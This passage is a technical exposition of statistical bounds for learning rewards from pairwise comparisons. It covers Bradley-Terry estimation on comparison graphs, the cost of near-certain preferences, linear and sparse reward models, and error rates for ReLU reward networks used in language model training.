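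Under this assumption, a connected graph is no longer enough. Pananjady and colleagues prove this using a special case called noisy sorting, in which the better item wins with the same probability in every comparison. Let α be the size of the largest set of items in which no two are compared with each other. If all the items outside this set are better than all those inside it, the results do not depend on the order within the set. The worst-case mean squared error in the choice probabilities is therefore at least α(α − 1)/(4d²), even with unlimited data on every edge.

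For the star with 20 items, α is 19 and the bound is 0.21. Predicting 50% for every pair, without any data, never gives an error above 0.24. The star is within a factor of two of the best plan under Bradley-Terry, but under transitivity alone, its data barely improve on that prediction in the worst case. The bound is 0.056 for the path and zero for the complete graph.

The worst case requires an unlucky arrangement, such as having the best item at the centre of the star. Pananjady and colleagues show that if the organiser assigns items to positions in the graph at random, consistent estimation becomes possible for many commonly used graphs. One of their estimators sorts the items by their average results and then fits probabilities that respect that order. Its error then depends on the graph only through the number of opponents each item has. When the compared pairs are themselves random,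 dropping the assumption of a Bradley-Terry curve increases the error rate by only logarithmic factors, according to earlier work that they cite. An organiser therefore has good reason to randomise the pairs unless they trust the curve, in which case they can choose among many graphs.

### Unequal items

Shah and colleagues' bound treats the graph and the range of scores separately, but the two interact. Suppose ten of the 20 items have a reward of 4 and ten have a reward of 0. A path that alternates between strong and weak items needs 14 times as much data as a path of items with equal rewards, because every comparison is lopsided. If the strong items fill one half of the path and the weak items fill the other, only one of the 19 comparisons is lopsided, and the path needs only twice as much data.

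Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, account for this by replacing the Laplacian with the Fisher information, which weights each edge by the slope of σ at the true reward difference. Their bound requires no limit on the scores and no knowledge of R. It can also require far fewer comparisons. For example, with 1,000 items whose largest scores grow with the number of items as they would for draws from a normal distribution, and with all constants set to 1, Shah and colleagues' bound requires about nine billion comparisons per pair, while Bong and Rinaldo's requires about 125 if judges compare only items of similar strength.

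Such a plan requires a rough ranking beforehand. Bong and Rinaldo suggest the ranking could come from earlier results, as in online games that match players of similar skill, but their theorem assumes the pairs are fixed in advance.

They also give a sufficient condition for Ford's condition to be likely to hold, so that a finite estimate exists. On a path, it requires far more comparisons than are needed. With 20 equal items it requires about 18,500, and only guarantees that the chance of failure is below 45%. A finite estimate exists on a path whenever, in every neighbouring pair, each item has beaten the other at least once. With ten comparisons per edge, 190 in all, the chance that this fails is 3.6%.

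### Sparse graphs and confidence intervals

The total error can be small even when one item's score has a large error. To rank items reliably, we need a bound on the largest error, and confidence intervals require the distribution of each error. Most such results assume a random graph in which each pair is compared with the same probability. Such a graph is connected once an item has somewhat more than log d opponents on average, where log d is about 7 for 1,000 items.

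In 2020 Ruijian Han and three co-authors proved that the largest error goes to zero if the average number of opponents exceeds the order of (log d)³ (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For 1,000 items, with constants set to 1, that is about 330 opponents. Other researchers reduced the requirement to the order of log d, the minimum for a connected graph. They used leave-one-out arguments, which refit the model without one item. The refitted scores don't depend on that item's results, which makes that item's error easy to analyse. The proof then shows that putting the item back barely changes the other scores.

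Normal approximations took longer to reach sparse graphs. The 2020 result required about d^0.9 opponents, or 500 in a list of 1,000. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, brought this down to just above (log d)^1.5, or about 18, by leaving out two items at a time. They show that an item's error is approximately

(wins − expected wins) / (sum of the slopes of σ over its comparisons).

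Suppose an item meets 18 equally strong opponents once each and wins 11 times instead of the expected 9. Its estimated score is too high by about 2/(18 × 0.25) = 0.44, slightly less than the standard error of 0.47. The opponents' own errors have little effect because they average out, which would not happen if the compared pairs formed a path.

The formula also shows a difference in accuracy between maximum likelihood and the random walk, which Negahban and colleagues had found almost indistinguishable in simulations with 400 items. Gao and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood attains the smallest possible constant in the total squared error and that the random walk does not, although the two agree to first order when all items are equally strong.

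An item's rank depends on the scores of all its rivals, so an interval for its score does not directly give an interval for its rank. Even for two items chosen in advance, 1,900 comparisons on the 20-item complete graph can separate them at the 95% level only if their estimated rewards differ by at least 0.39, which corresponds to a 60% chance that the higher-scored item wins. Gao and colleagues construct intervals for individual ranks, and Fang and colleagues describe a bootstrap that multiplies the data by random normal weights as effective for the same task.

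Recent work has moved on from random graphs to fixed ones. According to Fang and colleagues, Han and Xu proved the first normal approximations for likelihood-based estimates from rankings on such graphs in 2025. Their results allow items to have different numbers of opponents, within limits that a large star graph would violate.

Another approach to sparse data is to assume more structure. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) ranks language models separately for each task and assumes that the table of scores by model and task has low rank, meaning a few underlying factors explain most of it. Comparisons on one task then help estimate scores on another, which reduces the number of comparisons needed per task by a factor of the order of the problem's dimension.

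## Linear reward models and the cost of near-certain preferences, since 2021

Most responses in language model data appear in only one comparison, so Zhu and colleagues extended Shah and colleagues' bound from item scores to the linear reward w·φ(x, y), with the features φ held fixed. This gives an error in reward differences of order κ√(d/n). The curvature constant κ is 57 if reward differences can reach 4 and almost 3,000 if they can reach 8. Much of the later work is about reducing its influence.

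### The bound for linear rewards

The proof follows the one for item scores, except that zᵢ, the first response's features minus the second's, can now be any vector of length at most 2L. As before, Δ is the error in the weights and Λ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ. The lemma bounds √(Δ·ΛΔ), the root mean square error in reward differences over the compared pairs.

The slope of σ at a reward difference of t is

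σ′(t) = 1/(2 + exp(t) + exp(−t)).

It is smallest at the largest allowed reward difference, so κ = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R). With g for the gradient of the empirical risk at w∗, the argument for item scores then gives

√(Δ·ΛΔ) ≤ 2κ √(g·Λ⁻¹g).

R should be 2LB. Features of length at most L and weights of length at most B keep each reward between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in their proof and in a later theorem, but LB in the statement of the lemma. When 2LB = 4, the printed formula gives a κ of 9.5 instead of 57, which makes the bound six times too small.

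The next step is to bound the noise, measured by g·Λ⁻¹g, where g is the gradient. Let Vᵢ be the outcome of comparison i (1 if the first response won, 0 otherwise) minus the true probability that the first response would win. Then g = −(1/n) Σᵢ Vᵢzᵢ, and g·Λ⁻¹g is 1/n times the squared length of the projection of (V₁, …, Vₙ) onto a d-dimensional space. Because the reward has d weights, only d combinations of the n independent noise terms affect this quantity. Each combination has a variance of at most 1/4, so the expected value of g·Λ⁻¹g is at most d/(4n).

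Substituting this into the inequality above bounds the error by about

κ√(d/n).

Zhu and colleagues use an inequality for quadratic forms by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang to get a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. The inequality replaces d, the number of features, with d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 4,096 features for Mistral 7B. With that many, moving from a bound on the average to one that holds with 95% probability raises the squared bound by only 6%.

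If Λ has no inverse, which is always the case with fewer comparisons than features, the weights can change in some directions without changing the reward difference of any compared pair. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Λ, which extends the measure of error to those directions. The data contain no information about them, so the only limit on the error there is that the true and estimated weight vectors both have length at most B. This adds a term of order λB² to the squared bound. Including these directions matters when developers use the reward on responses unlike those that judges compared.

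The proof still holds when optimisation is imperfect. If training stops with an empirical risk ε above the minimum, the error bound increases by at most √(2κε). For R = 4, stopping 0.001 above the minimum can add up to 0.34 to the bound.

### Why near-certain preferences are expensive

The two-item case shows where κ comes from. If the items' rewards differ by t, n comparisons estimate t with a standard error of about 1/√(nσ′(t)). The table shows how many comparisons it takes to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

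| Reward difference | Better item wins | 1/σ′(t) | Comparisons needed | Expected upsets among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 952 | 114 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 5,660 | 102 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 40,500 | 100 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 | 298,000 | 100 |

When one item is much stronger than the other, the precision of the estimated reward difference depends almost entirely on the number of upsets, meaning wins by the weaker item. The stronger item nearly always wins whether the difference is 4 or 5, so its wins barely help distinguish the two. Upsets are more informative because they happen 1.8% of the time at a difference of 4 and 0.7% at 5. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 upsets, and each additional unit of difference makes upsets almost three times rarer.

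Near-certain preferences make rewards harder to estimate accurately, though not choice probabilities, since an error of 0.1 in a reward difference of 4 changes the winning probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who trains a language model to maximise the reward may not be able to ignore such an error, because the size of the reward affects the training.

### Why κ appears twice

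In the table, the squared error is proportional to 1/σ′(t), which is at most κ. The lemma's bound on the squared error, κ²d/n, has an additional factor of κ because the proof treats noise and curvature separately. The proof takes the variance of each outcome to be 1/4, as in an even contest, and the slope of σ to be 1/κ, as in the most lopsided one. But under the Bradley-Terry model the variance of an outcome equals the slope of σ at the true reward difference, so no single comparison can be both that noisy and that uninformative.

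The large-sample theory uses this equality to show that the covariance of the weights is A⁻¹/n, where A is the average of σ′(w∗·z)zzᵀ. Since A is at least 1/κ times the average of zzᵀ, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most κd/n. The lemma's bound on the root mean squared error is larger than the square root of κd/n by a factor of √κ, or 7.5 for R = 4. But the lemma holds at every sample size, while the asymptotic formula requires a large sample.

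### 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons

There is also a third route to a bound on the reward error, through the excess log loss. The population risk has zero slope at the true reward and a curvature of at least 1/κ, so

mean squared error in reward differences ≤ 2κ × (L(r̂) − L(r∗)).

For R = 4 and 10,000 comparisons, the uniform bound on the expected excess log loss was 0.08 for any number of features. This converts to a bound of 9.1 on the squared error, or 3.0 on the error. The uniform bound applies to new pairs from the same source, while the lemma concerns the pairs in the data.

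With d = 4,096 and constants set to 1 where they are unknown, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Bound | Squared error | Error at n = 10,000 | Comparisons for an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma | κ²d/n | 36 | 13 million |
| Asymptotic | κd/n | 4.8 | 232,000 |
| Uniform, converted from log loss | 16κ/√n | 3.0 | 821,000 |

An error of 36 is impossible here, because the true and fitted differences both lie between −4 and 4 and so are at most 8 apart. A rule that ignores the data and calls every pair a tie has an error of at most 4. Neither the lemma nor the asymptotic form guarantees that a model fitted to 10,000 comparisons does better than this rule. The converted bound guarantees a slight improvement. It is somewhat pessimistic, because the conversion uses the smallest slope of σ throughout. Solving instead for the largest error compatible with an excess log loss of 0.08 gives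 2.1.

These numbers are worst cases over all true rewards in the class and all sets of pairs, not estimates of a real reward model's error. The worst case for κ is a dataset in which every comparison is lopsided, which is unlikely when the responses come from the same language model, since many of them are about equally good. The ratio d/n is also a problem, because even if every pair were a tie, the asymptotic formula would give an error of 2√(d/n) = 1.28, enough to make a tie look like a 78% preference.

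The uniform bound is the tightest at this sample size because it uses the limit on the weights to restrict all 4,096 directions at once, while the lemma uses that limit only to keep reward differences within R. But the converted uniform bound shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of n, so the lemma gives a tighter bound beyond about 210 million comparisons.

### How many comparisons the asymptotic form needs

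The asymptotic formula cannot be accurate at n = 10,000 in this example. It implies an expected excess log loss of d/(2n) = 0.20, but the uniform bound guarantees that the estimate with limited weights has an excess loss below 0.08. This comparison does not show how large n must be for the formula to be accurate.

Ostrovskii and Bach's *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (2018; journal version 2021) addressed this using self-concordance, a property of the loss. For the log loss, it means that the third derivative in the reward difference is never larger in absolute value than the second, so changing a reward difference by s changes the curvature by a factor of at most exp(|s|). Within half a unit of the truth, for example, the curvature is at least 60% of its true value. The analysis then needs only the curvature at w∗ and a proof that ŵ gives nearly the same reward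 differences, not the smallest slope over the whole range from −R to R.

For a correct model, their condition is that n exceeds a constant times ρd², where ρ measures how flat the risk is at the true weights and is at most κ. Roughly, the product arises because the error in the weights, measured with the curvature matrix A, is typically about √(d/n), while a feature difference z, measured with A⁻¹, can be as large as √(ρd). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the reward difference of a single pair is at most about √(ρd²/n), which must be below 1 for the curvature to stay roughly constant.

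When the sample is large enough, the excess log loss is of order d/n, with no factor of κ. But the required sample size includes a factor of d², which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. Ostrovskii and Bach show that a sample size nearly proportional to d suffices if the feature differences, rescaled by the curvature, have light tails at all weights near w∗, not just at w∗. They also construct a modified logistic loss with a stronger form of self-concordance, for which the required sample size does not depend on ρ.

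Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, found the exact order of the required sample size when the feature differences are normally distributed. If the features are scaled so that the components of z are independent with variance 1, the length of w∗ is the standard deviation of the true reward differences. Let b be the larger of this length and e. If n is at least a constant times b(d + ln(1/δ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists and its excess log loss is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n. If n is below a smaller constant times b(d + ln(1/δ)), the chance that no finite estimate exists is at least δ. The estimate therefore reaches its asymptotic accuracy at the same sample size, up to a constant, at which it starts to exist. Ostrovskii and Bach's analysis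 had required n to grow like b⁸d for normal features, apart from logarithms.

This result requires no limit on the weights, and nothing in it grows exponentially. About one pair in b has a reward difference of at most 1, and these near-ties supply most of the information. Large reward differences are harmless as long as near-ties are also common.

Near-certain preferences affect how accurately we can estimate the weights from the data. Ignoring the terms for δ, Chardon and colleagues bound the error in the direction of the weights by a constant times √(d/(bn)) and the error in their length by a constant times √(b³d/n). As b grows, judges become more consistent and the direction gets easier to estimate. The length gets harder to estimate because it determines how certain the model should be about lopsided pairs. Multiplying all the weights by 1.5 barely changes the model's predictions for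 near-ties and leaves its predictions for lopsided pairs nearly certain.

Chardon and colleagues recall a sharper result for large samples. Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur found that a finite estimate almost always exists when d/n, the ratio of features to comparisons, is below a certain threshold, and almost never exists above it. The threshold is 0.5 if the true weights are zero, and their formula gives about 0.34 if reward differences have a standard deviation of 2. A model with 4,096 features would need about 12,000 comparisons to get below the 0.34 threshold. With 10,000 comparisons, some weights almost certainly rank every winner above its loser, and the estimate is finite only if a limit or penalty is added.

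Light tails alone do not give the same results. Suppose the components of z are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the true reward depends on a single feature with weight b, every pair has a reward difference of exactly b or −b, so there are no near-ties and the required sample size again grows exponentially with b. If the same total weight is spread evenly over all d features, reward differences are approximately normal, and the estimate behaves as it does for normal features until b reaches the order of √d. Chardon and colleagues give a general condition that requires enough near-ties and enough variation among them in every other direction. They prove that this condition is necessary up to logarithmic factors.

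### Choosing pairs to avoid exp(R)

Because near-ties are so informative, an organiser who can choose the pairs should be able to avoid exponential growth in the number of comparisons. Estimating a reward difference of 8 between two items with a standard error of 0.1 takes 298,000 direct comparisons. If three other items have rewards equally spaced between those two, we can instead estimate four differences of 2 and add them up. Each estimate needs a standard error of 0.05, which takes 3,810 comparisons, so the total is about 15,200. With steps of 2, the total for a reward difference R grows like R² instead of exp(R). For a difference of 4 the reduction is small, from 5,660 comparisons to 3,810.

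Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea to train language models on comparisons collected during training in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Several earlier methods compare a response from the current model with one from the initial model. As training progresses, the current model wins almost every time, even when its response is far from the best possible, so the comparisons provide little information.

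Their method works in about R rounds. In each round, a fixed opponent supplies the second response while training improves the model that supplies the first, and the resulting model becomes the opponent for the next round. If the opponent is still much worse than the best response, the best response would beat it almost every time. A model that wins nearly as often must then be better than the opponent by a fixed amount. After enough rounds, the opponent is good enough for the following inequality to apply. Let y∗ be the best response, y the model's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y′ in reward, then

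r∗(y∗) − r∗(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y∗ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The factor that converts probabilities into rewards is now 20R and no longer grows exponentially.

Chen and colleagues conclude that on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to find a model whose average reward is within ε of the best. This settled an open question about whether such a bound was possible. However, with constants set to 1, R⁷ is below exp(R) only when R exceeds about 21.5, where the weaker response wins once in two billion comparisons. The main theorem also assumes that choice probabilities are themselves linear in known features of the two responses, although an appendix extends it to more general models.

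The guarantee covers the quality of the final model's responses, not the accuracy of the reward. The method avoids the exp(R) sample requirement because it does not need to estimate how bad a bad response is. Estimating rewards accurately for all pairs, including those where one response is almost always preferred, still requires either many comparisons in which the usually rejected response is chosen or a chain of intermediate responses.

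In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the judge, the new method had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods. In a separate test of the opponent's role, a model trained for three rounds with an existing method beat the initial model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each training comparison came from the current model, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model.

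### When few features matter

The other factor in the bound, d/n, shrinks if most of the weights are zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of someone who chooses a phone mainly by its price, camera and interface. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, but nobody knows which ones, the best possible squared error is of order k ln(d/k)/n.

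The logarithm comes from not knowing which features matter. There are about 10^116 ways to choose k = 50 features out of d = 4,096, and the natural logarithm of that number is 267. The formula k ln(d/k) gives 220, which is the same up to a constant factor. A union bound over all the choices therefore increases the error bound about as much as 200 additional features would. At n = 10,000, k ln(d/k)/n is 0.022, compared with 0.41 for d/n.

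Yao and colleagues treat R as fixed, so κ does not appear in their rates, but their upper bound contains κ², as the lemma does. With 50 relevant features and R = 4, the lemma's error of 36 would fall to 8.4 if constants were 1, still more than the error of calling every pair a tie. With the constants in their theorem, it is about 81. If a sharper analysis could replace κ² with κ, as the asymptotic theory does for a known set of features, the error would be about 1.1, again with constants of 1.

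The estimator that attains the best rate must search all sets of k features, which is not feasible. The practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Yao and colleagues prove that the squared error of this alternative is of order √(k ln d/n) in general, and k ln d/n under an additional condition on Λ. In the example, these rates are 0.20 and 0.04. They also report that methods that exploit sparsity predicted preferences more accurately than standard methods on data for training language models.

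Whether the true weights are sparse depends on the choice of features. With one feature for each word in a vocabulary, a reader who cares about a few words has sparse weights. If the features are instead the coordinates of a language model's internal state, nothing in the linear model singles out those coordinates, since rotating them gives exactly the same class of rewards. But a reward that depends on 50 coordinates before the rotation will usually depend on all 4,096 afterwards.

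### Preferences without noise

Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, prove that the error can shrink like 1/n when the judge never makes mistakes, much faster than the usual 1/√n. This may seem surprising if upsets provide the information about lopsided pairs, since such a judge never produces an upset.

In the simplest example, pairs of numbers come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the judge always prefers the number with the higher probability density, which is the one closer to θ. Each answer shows which side of the pair's midpoint θ is on. After n answers, θ must lie between the closest midpoint below it and the closest one above it. Near θ, there are about 0.56n midpoints per unit of length, so this interval has an average length of about 3.5/n. With 1,000 pairs that is 0.0035, while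 the average of the 2,000 numbers has a standard error of 0.022. Four times as many pairs would cut the interval's average length to a quarter, but the standard error only to a half.

Jourdan and colleagues extend this to other distributions and to several dimensions, and prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate. Reaching that rate requires an estimator that agrees with every answer, as well as a judge who makes no errors. Minimising a log loss on the same error-free answers gives only the 1/√n rate.

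This doesn't contradict the dependence on κ, because the two results concern different unknowns. κ measures how hard it is to learn the size of a reward difference, and an error-free judge's answers contain no information about that size. With two fixed items, a million identical answers show which one is better but fit every positive reward difference equally well. In the normal example, the unknown is a location, and the variance, which sets the scale of the rewards, is known in advance. The fast rate also relies on the same near-ties that make estimation easier in the Bradley-Terry model. A pair whose midpoint is far from θ adds nothing to what pairs with closer midpoints have already shown.

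Chardon and colleagues' bound on the error in the direction of the weights also gives the fast rate when judges are almost free of error. A finite estimate is likely as long as b is below a constant times n/d. When b is close to that limit, the bound of √(d/(bn)) is of order d/n, and the bound on the error in the length of the weights is of the same order as the length itself.

Jourdan and colleagues don't claim that their estimator is ready for training language models. It needs pairs drawn from the distribution that the judge's preferences reflect, which they consider unrealistic for data collected in advance. It also needs every answer to be correct, because a single wrong answer can leave no value of θ that satisfies them all. InstructGPT's labellers, by comparison, disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the pairs.

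## General reward classes and neural networks, since 2023

The linear theory takes the features φ(x, y) as given, but developers usually train the features together with the head. The reward is then a complicated function of millions or billions of weights, and there is no fixed matrix Λ with which to measure errors. One solution is to ignore the weights and work with the choice probabilities that each candidate reward implies. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for any class of rewards that finitely many brackets can cover. They make three assumptions:

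- One response beats another with probability Φ(reward difference), where Φ is a known increasing function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Φ is σ.
- The true reward belongs to the class.
- Every reward in the class lies between 0 and a common maximum R, so reward differences are at most R.

The comparisons must also be independent draws from one distribution. Zhan and colleagues score whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A single response to a prompt is a trajectory with one step.

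### The bracketing proof

The proof covers the class with brackets, the pairs of lower and upper functions that Wong and Shen used. Unlike Wong and Shen, it defines a bracket's width as the gap between its two functions, summed over the two outcomes of a comparison, at the pair of responses where this sum is largest. Let N be the number of brackets of width 1/n needed to contain the class.

For the outcome of one comparison, let u be the upper function's value and p∗ the true probability. The expected value of u/p∗ is the sum of p∗ × u/p∗ over the two outcomes. The p∗ cancels, which leaves the sum of the two values of u. This is at most 1 + 1/n, because the lower function's two values add up to at most 1. Because the comparisons are independent, the product of all n ratios has an expected value of at most

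(1 + 1/n)ⁿ ≤ e.

By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds eN/δ with probability at most δ/N. The chance that this happens for any of the N upper functions is then at most δ. Every reward function r in the class has an upper function above it, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σᵢ ln(pᵣ/p∗) ≤ 1 + ln(N/δ) for every r in the class,

where pᵣ is the probability that r gives to the i-th observed outcome. So no candidate can fit the sample much better than the truth does. Zhan and colleagues use this to build a confidence set. It contains every reward function whose total log loss on the sample is within a constant times ln(N/δ) of the minimum, and the true reward is in the set with high probability.

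The second step shows that a candidate that fits the sample about as well as the truth must have nearly the right choice probabilities. Zhan and colleagues take this step from earlier papers, but it has a short proof with the square roots used for Hellinger distance. Let H² be the squared Hellinger distance between u and p∗, averaged over pairs of responses. On one comparison, the expected value of √(u/p∗) is the average over pairs of Σ√(u p∗), which is at most

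1 + 1/(2n) − H²/2.

The product of n such factors is at most exp(1/2 − nH²/2). Applying Markov's inequality and the union bound again gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every upper function,

nH² ≤ 1 + 2 ln(N/δ) − Σᵢ ln(u/p∗).

We now take the upper function above the maximum likelihood estimate r̂. Its likelihood is at least that of r̂, which is at least that of the truth, so the last sum cannot be negative. Therefore H² is at most (1 + 2 ln(N/δ))/n.

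For two outcomes, the total variation distance between two models is the difference in their winning probabilities, which is never larger than the Hellinger distance. Replacing u with the probabilities of r̂ changes the root mean square error by a term of order 1/n. Ignoring that term, the mean squared error in winning probabilities is at most (1 + 2 ln(N/δ))/n.

The last step converts probabilities into rewards. The slope of σ is at least 1/κ over the allowed range, so an error of s in a reward difference changes the winning probability by at least s/κ. Therefore

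mean squared error in reward differences ≤ κ²(1 + 2 ln(N/δ))/n.

The factor κ² comes from using winning probabilities as an intermediate step. Winning probabilities near 0 and 1 change very little with the reward. Hellinger distance is more sensitive there because it is computed from the square roots of the probabilities. A short calculation with angles shows that the squared error in a reward difference is at most (π²/2)κ times the squared Hellinger distance. Converting directly from Hellinger distance therefore replaces κ² with about 5κ. For R = 4, this reduces the factor from 3,205 to 279.

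Ordinary covers can also give fast rates when no outcome is too improbable. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves such a bound for behaviour cloning, in which a model learns by maximum likelihood to imitate an expert's actions. The proof uses a link between variance and excess risk like the one used in localisation. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of the smallest allowed probability. In a Bradley-Terry model that logarithm is roughly R, so the bound on excess log loss does not depend exponentially on R. The factor of κ appears only when this bound is converted into one on reward error.

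### What different classes cost

If the class is a finite list of N candidates, each candidate is a bracket of width zero. The 1 in the bound then disappears, and the mean squared error in reward differences is at most 2κ² ln(N/δ)/n. The slope bound κ is squared because this derivation first bounds the error in winning probabilities, then converts it to reward differences. Bounding the reward error directly from Hellinger distance gives about 10κ ln(N/δ)/n instead.

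With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and R = 4, the root mean square error in winning probabilities is at most 0.058 with probability 95%. This converts to a bound of 3.3 in reward differences, or 0.97 if we convert directly from Hellinger distance. For the same class, the earlier union bound on the excess log loss was 0.24, which converts to 5.2 in reward differences. The likelihood argument gives a tighter bound because a candidate far from the true reward function almost never fits the data better than it does, whereas the union bound allows for the same sampling error in every candidate.

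For linear rewards, we cover the ball of weights and turn each small ball into a bracket. If two weight vectors are ε apart, their reward differences are at most 2Lε apart, and because σ never has a slope above 1/4, their winning probabilities are at most Lε/2 apart. Balls of radius 1/(2Ln) keep every winning probability within 1/(4n) of the one at the centre. Adding and subtracting 1/(4n) for both outcomes then gives a bracket of width 1/n. It takes at most (1 + 4BLn)^d such balls to cover all weights of length at most B, so

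ln N ≤ d ln(1 + 4BLn).

Zhan and colleagues write R for the length of the features, so in their notation the cost is of order d log(BRn).

For R = 4 in our notation and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 11.3. With 4,096 features, the bound requires about 585 million comparisons to guarantee a root mean square error of 1 in reward differences, or 45 million by the direct route. The lemma for linear rewards, which uses the geometry of the features, requires 13 million.

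Part of the difference is the logarithm, which comes from covering the whole class at a single fine scale. Van de Geer's entropy integral uses brackets of many widths and, near the truth, covers only a small neighbourhood. For a linear reward, covering a neighbourhood of radius s takes about (s/u)^d brackets of width u. The logarithm then integrates to a constant, and the squared Hellinger distance is of order d/n.

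With richer classes, a single scale costs more than a logarithm. For β-smooth functions of d features, ln N at width 1/n grows like n^(d/β), so after division by n the bound doesn't shrink at all unless β exceeds d. Wider brackets help. If their width is u, the same proof gives

H² ≤ u + 2 ln(N(u)/δ)/n,

and the best choice of u leads to a rate of n^(−β/(β+d)). For one feature with a limited slope and a million comparisons, this is 0.001, with constants set to 1. The entropy integral gives 0.0001.

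### An estimation bound for ReLU networks

The bracketing argument assumes that the class contains the true reward. Networks of a fixed size can rarely represent that reward exactly, so a theory of networks also has to account for approximation error. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this error in fully connected ReLU networks, where each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero.

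In their setting, a context is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube, and every context has the same finite list of K possible responses. The true reward of each response is a β-smooth function of the context. Choices can follow the Bradley-Terry model, Thurstone's model or certain models that allow ties. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared reward error of the maximum likelihood network, added over the K responses and averaged over contexts, is at most a constant times

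(κ/λ₂) × [√K (ln n)² n^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)].

Here λ₂ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian. The constant depends on d, β and the largest possible log loss.

The best attainable rate for such functions is n^(−2β/(d+2β)), whose exponent is twice the one Luo and colleagues obtain. Their rate is slower because they bound the excess risk by twice the largest sampling gap over the whole class, plus the approximation error. To bound this gap, they cover the networks with small balls, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each centre and use the union bound. This gives √(ln N/n), where N is the number of balls. A localised argument would give ln N/n, because loss differences near the truth have small variance.

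The approximation error term in Luo and colleagues' bound is also larger than necessary. They use the limited slope of the log loss, so an error of a in the rewards adds a term proportional to a. But the population risk is flat at the true reward, so the error actually increases the risk by an amount proportional to a².

In both places the bound contains the square root of what a sharper analysis would give. The best network depth is therefore the same in both analyses, and the final bound is the square root of the sharper one. In terms of data, an accuracy that requires m comparisons at the classical rate requires m² under this bound. For β = 1 and all constants and logarithms set to 1, a squared error of 0.1 requires:

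| Features | Classical rate | Brackets of one width | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| 20 | 100 billion | 10²¹ | 10²² |

The theorem assumes a fixed list of responses, which limits how well it applies to language models. Even if every pair of responses is compared equally often, λ₂ is 2/(K − 1), so the bound grows like K^(3/2). This growth is acceptable for five recommendations but not for all possible paragraphs of text. Rarely compared responses also weaken the bound. Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the fourth appears in only one comparison. The excess risk can still go to zero, since that pair hardly affects it, but the bound on the reward error does not.

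The networks in the theorem are also much larger than anyone would use. For β = 1, ten features and 16,384 comparisons, the network has a width of 45,600 and a depth of about 43,000, which makes roughly 90 trillion weights. The bound on its excess log loss exceeds 100 million.

Luo and colleagues trained far smaller networks in their experiments, which used this number of comparisons and ten features. The two possible responses had rewards that were opposite sine waves of the context. The networks had widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13, which gave them between 64 and about 20 million weights, and the researchers ran each design 50 times. Performance improved with size at first and then got worse, as expected from the trade-off between approximation and statistical error. Many designs came close to the best result, so a developer wouldn't need to know how smooth the reward is to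 choose a reasonable one.

In a second experiment, they replaced the true choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As they altered more comparisons, the chosen responses became worse and more variable. They did not vary the number of comparisons in either experiment, so the experiments do not test the rate.

### A risk bound with the classical exponent

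In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) reach the classical exponent with an inequality that uses the small variance of loss differences near the truth. They train a ReLU network to compute a reward from a fixed embedding, which represents each prompt and response as d numbers between 0 and 1. This matches the practice of training a head on frozen features.

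They measure error by a truncated Kullback-Leibler risk, the average of ln(p∗/p̂) with each logarithm capped. Without the cap, a single outcome to which the network gives almost zero probability could dominate the risk. The squared Hellinger distance is at most half the truncated risk, so the result also bounds the error in the estimated choice probabilities.

The rate depends on how often the comparisons are lopsided. Suppose that the chance of drawing a pair in which a given outcome has probability t or less is at most Ct^α, for some α between 0 and 1. Up to logarithms and the depth of the network, the risk is then of order

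n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)).

At α = 1 this is the classical rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)), and at α = 0 it is n^(−β/(β+d)), the same as for brackets of a single width. In this setting α = 1 always holds, because the smoothness assumption bounds the rewards. If reward differences are at most R, every outcome has probability at least 1/(1 + exp(R)), so the condition holds with C = 1 + exp(R), which is about 56 for R = 4. Lopsided pairs therefore affect the constant but not the exponent.

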